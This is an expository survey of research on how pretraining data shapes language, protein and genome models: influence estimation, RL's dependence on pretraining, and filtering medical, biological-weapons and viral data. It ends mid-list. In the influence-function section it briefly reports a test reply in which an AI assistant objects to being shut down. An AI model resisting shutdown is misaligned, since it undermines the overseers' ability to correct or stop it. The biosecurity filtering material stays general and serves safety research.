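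Other controlled experiments show how strongly pretraining shapes the results of reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Meterez and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data written in several formats. Reinforcement learning quickly made one format dominate the models' answers and suppressed the others. Which format dominated depended partly on model size.

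In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested whether changing a model's earlier training data changes how much it gains from reinforcement learning. They used reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, on a game that involves reaching a target number by arithmetic. Qwen improved far more. Before this training, it already checked its work and abandoned approaches that weren't working, which Llama rarely did. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Continued pretraining on mathematical text selected for the same habits also worked. A modest amount of the right data gave Llama habits that reinforcement learning could then reward.

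Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) reconciled much of the dispute in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic reasoning problems and controlled which ones appeared at each stage of training. Reinforcement learning raised the number of problems a model could solve, given 128 attempts at each, only when the training problems were slightly harder than those it had mastered in pretraining. Training on easy problems mostly improved the first attempt, and the model learned little from problems that were far too hard. The model could also transfer its reasoning to a new kind of story problem, but only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that kind.

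## Tracing a language model's abilities to its data, and removing the data

Researchers who write their own training problems know exactly which examples a model has seen. For a model trained on billions of web pages, they have to use influence estimation to work backwards from an answer to the pages that made it likely, or run filtering experiments, in which they remove pages and train again.

### What influence estimation calculates

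Suppose a model generates a correct warning that two drugs are dangerous together, and a researcher wants to know how much one document contributed to that warning. The researcher could find out directly by training a second model without the document and comparing the probabilities the two models assign to the warning. Doing this for each of five million documents would take five million training runs.

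An influence function estimates the outcome from the finished model alone. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The method imagines giving document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in training. The best parameters $\theta$ then shift slightly, and so does any quantity $f$ that depends on them, such as the log-probability of an answer. The document's influence is the rate of that change when $\epsilon$ is zero:

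$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ lists how much the loss on the document would change with each parameter. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the whole corpus. Multiplying by its inverse makes the parameter shift larger where the other documents constrain the parameters less. $\nabla f$ then converts the shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. Adding one more copy of the document to a corpus of $N$ documents corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$.

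Suppose a model has one parameter, and training on squared error sets it to the average of 99 numbers. If that average is 10 and we add the number 110, the formula predicts a rise of 100/99, or about 1.01. Recalculating the average gives 11, a rise of exactly 1. The estimate is slightly off because it follows a straight line from the starting point, while the true relationship is curved.

The errors can be much larger in a language model. The full Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, so Grosse and colleagues approximate it and consider only some of the parameters in each layer. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters, but many settings fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Earlier studies found that influence functions match the results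 of retraining poorly for this reason.

Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate something easier, namely what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit the document better, with a penalty for moving away from its current parameters and outputs. This leaves out some effects the document could have had earlier, such as helping the model reorganise its internal workings halfway through training.

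### Checking the estimates by retraining

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether removing influential examples affects a model's accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, some of which require subtraction or counting. They then estimated each example's influence on 50 test questions, removed the most influential examples, and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining examples. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. The gradient method is an alternative that leaves out the Hessian and takes less compute.

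| Examples removed | Random choice | Gradient method | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |

Removing influential examples hurt performance far more than removing random ones, so the estimates contain information about cause and effect. The method that needs less compute also provided most of that information. On a second dataset, removing the 2,500 most influential of 10,000 examples lowered accuracy to 74 percent, compared with 81 percent when 2,500 were removed at random.

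These checks cover only fine-tuning data. The same test on pretraining data would require pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model many times, which Ruis and colleagues considered too expensive. Their conclusions about pretraining therefore assume that the estimates are about as accurate for pretraining data, even though pretraining is much longer and changes the model much more than fine-tuning does.

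### Documents that state a fact and documents that show a procedure

Grosse and colleagues found that the influence on a typical output was spread across many training passages, which suggests that the models were not copying a few of them. Larger models also drew on passages more abstractly related to the output. One test used a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were about unrelated subjects, such as bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene about a spaceship's lonely computer and a story about a man near death in a desert.

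A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For the prompt "Dante was born in", a passage that mentions Florence before Dante would probably have little influence on the answer "Florence".

Ruis and colleagues used the method to compare recall with reasoning. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope between two points, and solving linear equations. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer.

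For factual questions, a document that influenced one answer usually had no similar influence on another. For mathematical questions of the same type but with different numbers, the rankings of documents by influence were strongly correlated. A page that helped the model find one slope tended to help it find others. The correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, so shared wording doesn't explain it. Some of it, though, seems to come from the way the models lay out their steps.

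The researchers also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found the answer for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, other documents among the 5 million sampled contained steps of the solution but ranked too low to make the top 500. The influential documents often showed the method instead. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

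So the models seem to answer factual questions partly from documents that state the fact, and mathematical questions from documents that show a procedure. Gu and colleagues' experiment with worked slope examples supports the claim about mathematics, because their small model learned to solve slope problems it had never seen. The evidence on factual questions is more mixed. In 2025, Chang and colleagues found that the passages with the most influence on a factual answer often don't state the fact, although they state it more often in larger models.

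The main weakness of Ruis and colleagues' study is that 2.5 billion tokens are a small sample of a pretraining corpus. The models might have relied on rare documents, missing from the sample, that contained the exact calculations. The researchers think this is unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant, and some of the answers were in the sample but were not influential. This argument is reasonable for sums with small numbers but weaker for harder reasoning, which they did not test.

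The results are also relevant to whether code improves reasoning. Compared with their share of the corpus, pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common among the most influential documents for mathematical questions, and other code sources were twice as common. Similar sources were also overrepresented among the documents that made the models' answers less likely. Code therefore had large effects in both directions, which fits the mixed results of retraining experiments.

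### How influence changes during training

A document's effect may also depend on when the model reads it. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied this by scoring training passages on how far they moved a model's parameters towards their final values. If $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are the parameters before and after a training step, and $\theta^{*}$ are the final ones, the step's contribution is

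$$\lVert\theta^{*}-\theta_t\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta^{*}-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

For example, a model with only two parameters might be at (0, 0) now and end its training at (3, 4). The squared distance to the end is 25. A step to (1, 0) would reduce it to 20, a contribution of 5. A step to (0, −1) would instead increase it to 34, a contribution of −9. The researchers divided each step's contribution among the passages that the model read in that step.

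They applied the measure to 18 model configurations from the open Pythia and PolyPythia families, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Passages about books and literature contributed relatively more early in training, and passages about science and computing contributed more later. This pattern was broadly the same across model sizes, random starting values and data orders. Passages that the largest model predicted badly contributed most in the middle of training. Near the end of a run with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, 8 to 10 percent of passages moved the parameters away from their final values, compared with about 1 percent or less in the first half.

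Many developers already put more mathematics and code into the later stages of pretraining, and Nishida and colleagues see their results as support for this practice. The support is modest, because moving towards the final parameters is not the same as gaining an ability. When they measured influence on the loss for particular subjects, they did not consistently find the shift from literature to science. Their estimates were also least accurate early in training. On the smallest model, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 0.62 near the start and 0.95 in a late stage. Showing that the order of subjects matters would require training models on the same data in different orders.

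### Removing a subject from the corpus

Filtering experiments test cause and effect more directly than influence estimates do. In these experiments, the forget domain is the subject researchers want the model to do worse on, and the retain domains are the subjects where they want its performance to stay the same.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose medicine as the forget domain. Their aim was to learn how developers could prevent dangerous abilities, but small models are too weak to show whether such an ability is missing. Biology was the most demanding retain domain because it is so close to medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the web corpus filtered for educational value, and compared three ways of removing medical text:

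| Method | What happens to medical text |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | The corpus loses every document that a classifier labels medical |
| Token masking | The model reads medical tokens as context, but training does not teach it to predict them |
| Token removal | A placeholder replaces each medical token, and training does not teach the model to predict the original |

Filtering single tokens is useful because medical text is scattered across many documents. Only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier labelled 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the token labels. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical sentences in other documents. Among models with 521 million parameters, those trained with token filtering had a lower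 loss on biology than those trained with document filtering that had the same loss on medicine.

To find the medical tokens, Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels across the whole corpus with little compute. The classifier reads text in both directions because the words on both sides of "virus", for example, determine whether it is a medical or a computing term.

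### The compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering by asking how much computation it wastes. Suppose a model trained on filtered data with $C_f$ units of computation reaches some loss on medical articles, and a model trained on unfiltered data needs only $C_b$ units to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

For the largest models, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, and document filtering about 30-fold. This means a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

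The figure of 7,000 is less precise than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the measured models. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to model size, the largest model in the main series used about 890 times as much computation as the smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation would therefore be smaller than any in the series. The ranking of the methods doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

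The slowdown grew with scale for both kinds of filtering. This follows from the scaling laws. Suppose the part of the medical loss that training can remove is $aC^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and $bC^{-\beta}$ with it. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the slowdown gives

$$S = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_f^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

If the exponents were equal, the slowdown would be the same at every scale. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent with filtering, so $1-\beta/\alpha$ is positive and the slowdown increases with computation. With made-up exponents of 0.05 without filtering and 0.03 with it, a hundred times as much computation would make the slowdown about six times larger.

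They did not establish why filtering lowers the exponent, but Dai and Zheng's account of data mixtures suggests an explanation. A small model improves on medical articles mostly by learning grammar and common words, which it can learn from any text, so filtering does it little harm. A larger model already has these basics and needs specialised medical knowledge to improve further. Filtering harms it much more because the filter has removed most of that knowledge.

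Filtered models' medical loss still falls as they grow, but more slowly than that of unfiltered models. A growing slowdown therefore doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less medicine than smaller ones.

### Effects on answers

Loss on medical text is a somewhat unfair measure of token filtering, because the method directly prevents the model from being trained to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no effect on other sciences or on nonscientific subjects.

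Another language model rated the token-filtered models' answers to open questions about health as three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's. The paper reports a tenfold drop in correctness in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a weaker effect.

Timing also mattered, as filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40 percent of the way through training. Developers who filter only the last stages risk starting after the model has already learned the unwanted material.

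Filtering a dangerous subject out of a model's training data might make it harder for the model to recognise and refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with token filtering refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers think token filtering makes refusal easy because the model only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. The same models were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease, which were both unfamiliar.

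### Biological knowledge in larger models

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered by document but used larger models and a subject closer to the real concern. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, with documents removed if they covered biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A search for listed terms, which took little compute, flagged suspicious documents. The stronger filter removed all of them, which was 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in the final stage. In the weaker filter, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and cleared about half of them.

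The researchers measured knowledge of the forget domain with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, while random guessing would score 25 percent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the choices.

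On that second version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss on tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge outside biology. They repeated a little of the filtered data so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, but earlier work on repetition suggests this would hardly matter.

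The researchers also tried adding false information. They had another language model rewrite about 24,000 separate documents on the same kind of biology to include errors, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the forget domain. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess well, so a score on such a test can rise without any gain in correct knowledge.

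Anthropic published a related study in 2025, *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues. According to Rathi and Radford, it also used classifiers to remove whole documents and found that this effectively suppressed abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Further training can restore filtered knowledge, so filtering an open-weight model does not permanently prevent it from acquiring the ability.

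### When the prompt supplies the missing information

O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtered models by giving them the information they lacked. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary.

Filtering had therefore removed stored facts but not the ability to read a scientific text and use it. That ability comes from the whole corpus, and removing it would make the model useless for many other purposes. If the filtered information is public, a model that can search the web may recover much of it. But a person could find it by searching too, so the model may add little. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the ability to use new text can even be an advantage, because the developer can supply sensitive reference material to trusted users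 and withhold it from others.

This result is consistent with the poor answers of Rathi and Radford's filtered models, whose prompts contained medical questions but not the information needed to answer them. A model that can find an answer in a passage may still be unable to give a useful answer about bone cysts without a passage to draw on.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as toxicity. A technical fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model can't state it without having learned it, but a model can put together a rude reply from ordinary words. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful replies than models trained on unfiltered data.

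### French in an English corpus

GPT-2 is a useful test of what it means to "remove" data. OpenAI trained it on English documents and released it in 2019. Some of the documents contained a few words of French, such as a quoted sentence in an English anecdote. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 still showed some basic ability in French when the prompt included suitable examples.

The corpus consisted of English documents, but some of them contained French. The case shows that a model can learn some of a language from a corpus with no documents in that language, but not that it can learn a language without any examples of it.

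This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' finding that a model learns nothing about facts below a certain frequency, because a language is a skill. Every fragment of French, on any subject, gives some practice with the same common words and grammar, and the vocabulary French shares with English helps too. Only the passages that mention a particular date or dosage can teach it. A few stray fragments are therefore a bigger problem when developers want to remove a broad skill than when they want to remove an isolated fact.

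### How far the results extend

Medicine may be easier to filter than a dangerous subject because it has a distinctive vocabulary and thousands of published exam questions help to define it. Rathi and Radford still had to make debatable choices, such as counting virology as medicine but leaving out public health and psychiatry. The boundary is harder to draw when the same laboratory technique appears in vaccine research and in weapons work. WMDP-Bio is closer to the real concern, but it tests factual knowledge. Neither experiment measured the planning and practical judgement that a long and difficult project also requires.

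Both experiments also used models far smaller than those of most concern. The growing slowdown is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples that a filter misses. Gu and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility. A filter that removes 99 of every 100 mentions makes a fact a hundred times rarer, and their measured exponent implies that a model about 55 times larger would learn it anyway. If a 1.8-billion-parameter model could only just learn a fact from the full corpus, a model with about 100 billion parameters could learn it from the filtered one. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates a long way from small models and invented biographies.

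How much text a filter misses matters more than the share it catches. Catching 99 percent of medical text instead of 90 percent removes only a tenth more text, but it cuts what remains by 90 percent. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled tokens and found that even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing every token that might be medical. In their experiments, this further raised the models' loss on medical text but also made them worse at everything else. Good labels may also be harder to get for the largest models. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, which a developer at the frontier can't do.

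A filter can also miss text that teaches an ability without mentioning the subject. Rathi and Radford's classifier looks for medical knowledge, which is only a stand-in for whatever makes a model better at medicine. Ruis and colleagues' findings suggest that a subject filter would miss more of the text behind reasoning than of the text behind factual answers. If factual answers depend on documents that state the fact, the filter can find many of those documents. But the documents behind reasoning may be about other subjects if what matters is that they demonstrate a general procedure, and a developer can't remove those without harming the retain domains.

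A model could then combine a general procedure with the facts that remain, for example by inferring a drug interaction from separate articles on how the liver breaks down each drug. Protein models raise a similar problem when developers leave out viral sequences but related ones remain. The filtered language models scored near chance on the exams, which shows that they made few such inferences, but models of 1.8 billion parameters reason poorly even about subjects they were trained on. The same test on a much stronger model would be more informative. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by estimated influence instead of by subject, which could catch some of the text that a subject filter misses if the estimates are accurate enough for pretraining data.

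## Protein and genome models: what leaving out viral data does

Protein and genome databases allow a cleaner test of data filtering than text does, because most entries name the organism the sequence came from. Developers filtering text have to guess where a subject such as medicine begins and ends. With a biological database, a developer can leave out every entry labelled viral, then measure how well the model handles viral proteins using only what it learned from other organisms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says data filtering is increasingly common for specialised biological models, as it already is for language models.

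### Learning from sequences without labels

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. They write DNA the same way, using four letters for its building blocks, the nucleotides. Each letter is a token for the models in this section.

*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that the genome model Evo 2 learns to predict the next nucleotide, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, learns to fill in hidden amino acids. The training program picks 15 percent of the amino acids in a sequence, hides most of them, and adjusts the model to give the original amino acids a higher probability.

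Neither kind of training uses labels for what a sequence does, but the model can still learn something about function because natural selection has shaped the sequences. A mutation that breaks an essential protein usually leaves the organism with few or no offspring, so the broken version rarely appears in databases. If almost every relative of a protein has the same amino acid at some position, a change there is probably harmful, and a model that predicts the position well will give that change a low probability.

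Researchers use this to score mutations. They hide one position and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the new and the original amino acid:

$$s = \log p(\text{mutant}) - \log p(\text{original}).$$

Suppose the model gives 0.60 to the original amino acid, 0.15 to one replacement and 0.003 to another. The scores are about −1.4 and −5.3, so the second replacement looks much more harmful. The model can score replacements without laboratory measurements, but it needs enough related sequences. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, 2025) reports that earlier work found a protein model's performance depends closely on how many similar sequences were in its training data.

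### Billions of sequences, a few hundred experiments

Machines read DNA quickly and cheaply, and software translates genes into protein sequences, but finding out what a protein does or what shape it folds into takes laboratory work. The training data reflect this difference both for Evo 2, which Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, and for ESM3, a family of protein models that learns from structures and descriptions of function as well as sequences.

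| Kind of data | Collection | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Raw DNA | Evo 2's dataset | Over 8.8 trillion nucleotides |
| Raw protein sequences | ESM3's sequence databases | About 2.78 billion proteins |
| Measured protein structures | ESM3's structure data | About 200,000 |
| Measured effects of mutations | ProteinGym, a standard benchmark | 217 experiments |

In a typical ProteinGym experiment, a laboratory makes many versions of one protein, each with a small change, and measures how well each version works. One experiment can therefore supply many measurements, but they are all about the same protein.

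According to Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers added hundreds of millions of synthetic data points because measured structures and functions were so limited. Fewer than one in a thousand of the model's 236 million training structures came from a laboratory, and the rest are predictions by other models. These predictions give ESM3 more examples of how sequence relates to shape, but no new measurements.

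Most of what these models learn about function must therefore come from raw sequences, the same data that developers filter. The shortage of measurements also makes the effect of filtering harder to judge. Only about 30 of ProteinGym's experiments involve viral proteins, so a few unusual ones can shift the average.

### Removing viral proteins at five model sizes

The most thorough test is by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with the ESM-2 design from scratch, at 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The full corpus had 49.5 million protein sequences, each standing for a cluster of similar ones. Four filters removed progressively more of it:

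| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and closely related proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Each filter removes everything that the narrower filters remove. Every model processed about 315 billion tokens, so filtering did not shorten training. Instead, the filtered models trained on the remaining sequences up to 5 percent more often. There are 3-billion-parameter models only for the full corpus and the two widest filters.

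Maiwald and colleagues then tested the models in three ways. They measured loss on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral sequences kept out of training. They also compared the models' mutation scores with the ProteinGym measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the model ranks the mutations in the measured order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Finally, they used a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the chain folds.

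Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' correlation with measured mutation effects rose by 0.196 on viral proteins. For models trained with all viruses excluded, it rose by only 0.071, about 36 percent as much, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 to 60 percent. On non-viral proteins, the gains were nearly identical, at 0.232 for the unfiltered models and 0.231 for the filtered ones.

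The next table shows what excluding all viruses did at each size, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation with viral mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The changes in correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models. A developer who tested the filter on small models would have concluded that it had almost no effect on mutation prediction. Even with viral data, small models learned little that was specific to viruses, so removing that data had little effect on them. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that small models tend not to learn material that is rare in the corpus.

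Removing viral sequences from the training data changed loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at every model size. Models therefore seem to learn little about other proteins from viral sequences, though removing less than 1 percent of a corpus would probably do little harm anyway.

### What the model can learn from related proteins

The filtered models' gain of 0.071 must have come from non-viral proteins. Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as other proteins, and some have close relatives in other organisms. The widest filter also removed about 1.9 million of these non-viral relatives. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the loss on viral proteins by a further 0.086, half as much again as removing the viruses alone. It made no detectable difference in the two smallest models, so only the larger models had been using the relatives to predict viral sequences.

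Still, the closest data mattered most per sequence. In the 650-million-parameter model, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised viral loss only 1.6 times as much. The narrower filters had little effect on loss for the virus families they left in the corpus, which suggests that a model learns little about one virus family from data on another. This is relevant to proposals to restrict access to data on particular viruses.

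How much a model can learn about viral proteins from non-viral ones also depends on the task. In the two largest models, filtering hurt predictions of a mutated viral protein's stability less than it hurt predictions of its fitness, meaning how well the protein does its job. A plausible reason is that stability depends on physical rules common to all proteins, while fitness depends more on what a particular virus needs.

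Excluding all viruses from the training data only slightly worsened predictions of which parts of a viral protein touch. Precision on viral proteins fell by 1.7 percentage points for the model with 650 million parameters and 2.8 points for the one with 3 billion. On non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.7 and 0.6 points, respectively. Viral data are therefore largely unnecessary for predicting some properties of viral proteins, but much more important for predicting others.

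Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and corpus, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also stopped after 150,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, while the gap was still widening. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter had raised viral loss by 0.058 after 25,000 steps and by 0.147 at the end. Longer training would probably have made the filters look more effective. Filtering could be less effective for protein models that look up related sequences when they make a prediction, since they could find the missing sequences that way. As with filtered language models, a modest amount of further training on the missing data restored the lost performance.

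### What the average hides

The average drop of 0.124 on viral mutations comes from 31 experiments, few of which had a drop close to that size. The correlation fell by 0.342 in the six experiments on retrovirus proteins, but by only 0.018 in the nine experiments on a second virus family and 0.010 in the five on a third. It fell by 0.294 in a fourth family, but with only three experiments this could be chance. Retroviruses are the only family for which the 3-billion-parameter results clearly show a loss. Without the retrovirus experiments, the average drop would be about 0.07.

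The increase in loss was even more uneven across families. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses accounted for about 78 percent of the total increase in the 3-billion-parameter model. They made up 18 percent of the viral test sequences and only about 3 percent of the viral sequences removed from training.

Filtering worsened predictions most for retroviruses because the unfiltered models had learned them best. The largest unfiltered model had a loss of 1.05 on retroviral proteins, which means it typically gave the correct amino acid a probability of 0.35. For the next-best family, the loss was 1.64 and the probability 0.19. Guessing evenly among 20 amino acids would give 0.05. Across 30 groups of viruses, filtering tended to worsen predictions more for the groups that the unfiltered model had predicted better.

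A small drop in score on a protein family can therefore mean either that the filtered model learned what it needed from other proteins, so the filter failed, or that the unfiltered model was never very good at that family, so there was little ability to remove. Telling these apart requires the unfiltered model's score as well as the size of the drop. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, and a better model might learn from the same data what ESM-2 did not.

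In the 650-million-parameter model, the average increase in loss across all viruses also overstates the increase for the viruses that worry biosecurity experts. Those that Maiwald and colleagues classed as pathogens of concern made up 15 percent of the viral test sequences but under 6 percent of the total increase in loss. None of the three tests measures the ability to cause harm.

### ESM3-open, which has an unfiltered counterpart

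ESM3-open is the smallest ESM3 model, with 1.4 billion parameters that its developers released to the public. They first removed 10.6 million sequences that resembled viral proteins or proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords for describing a protein's function in a prompt.

To measure the effect, the developers trained a second model with the same computation and no filtering. Hayes reports these results:

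| Test | Unfiltered | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with mutation effects, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with mutation effects, non-viral proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy of predicted viral structures (1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The drop of 0.11 on viral mutations falls between the drops that Maiwald and colleagues found for models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The two studies used different designs, corpora and filters, so their agreement makes the result more credible. Performance again fell less on structure prediction than on mutation prediction.

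ESM3-open's average score of 0.17 matches that of a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another in proteins generally. But an average is too little evidence for Hayes's conclusion that the model has essentially no information about how the tested virus families evolved. A model could beat the table on one family and do worse on another, and Maiwald and colleagues' results show how much families can differ.

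Published counts of training data may also include data that a model did not train on. Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* gives 2.78 billion natural proteins as ESM3-open's training data. That is the total for all the ESM3 sequence databases, including about 200 million antibody sequences that, according to the developers' paper, ESM3-open did not train on. The figure seems to describe the data for the whole ESM3 family.

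### Evo 2, which has none

The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include every virus that infects humans, out of its training data. Brixi and colleagues found that the model had high perplexity on these genomes, meaning it predicted them badly. Its probabilities also did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* adds that the model produced only random DNA when prompted for human viruses.

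These results are consistent with the exclusion having worked, but nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if it had been trained on the missing genomes. Viral proteins are hard for unfiltered models too. ESM3, for example, scored 0.28 on viral proteins and 0.46 on others. That difficulty could explain part of Evo 2's poor performance. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, states that removing the sequences weakened Evo 2's performance. This is probably true, given the controlled results for protein models, but Evo 2's own results cannot show how much of the weakness came from the removal.

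Cost is a likely reason for the missing comparison. The larger Evo 2 model has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of $6ND$ operations, that took roughly 800 times the computation of the largest ESM3 run with 1.4 billion parameters. Training a second model on unfiltered data would have doubled the cost and produced the kind of model the developers wanted to avoid building. Comparing much smaller versions would be cheaper, but Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that it would understate the effect at full size.

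### The designed bacteriophages

In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Some of the designs produced working phages in the laboratory. This result does not necessarily show that a model can design viruses after its developers have removed viral data.

But the developers had kept phages in the training data. According to *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, the first Evo models' training data contained about 80,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea, and over 2 million sequences from phages and plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their main genome. Evo 2's dataset also includes phages. The designed phages are therefore evidence of what a genome model can do when its training data include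 many close relatives of the target, but not of what it could do for the viruses its developers excluded.

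## Whether a dataset can predict a model's risk

Filtering experiments start with a known change to the data and measure what happens to the model. Regulators and biosecurity experts would like to use a description of a model's training data to predict the harm someone could do with the model. If that worked, they could assess a model before anyone tested or even trained it.

### The argument in five premises

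Suppose a developer leaves viruses that infect humans out of a training set and concludes that nobody can use the model to make one more dangerous. The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

1. The hazardous capability requires particular training data.
2. People can identify those data in advance.
3. Outsiders can find out whether the developer used them.
4. Nothing fills the gap later, whether by retrieval (looking material up while answering), further training, or inference from what the model did learn.
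5. The capability would make a real difference to someone trying to cause harm.

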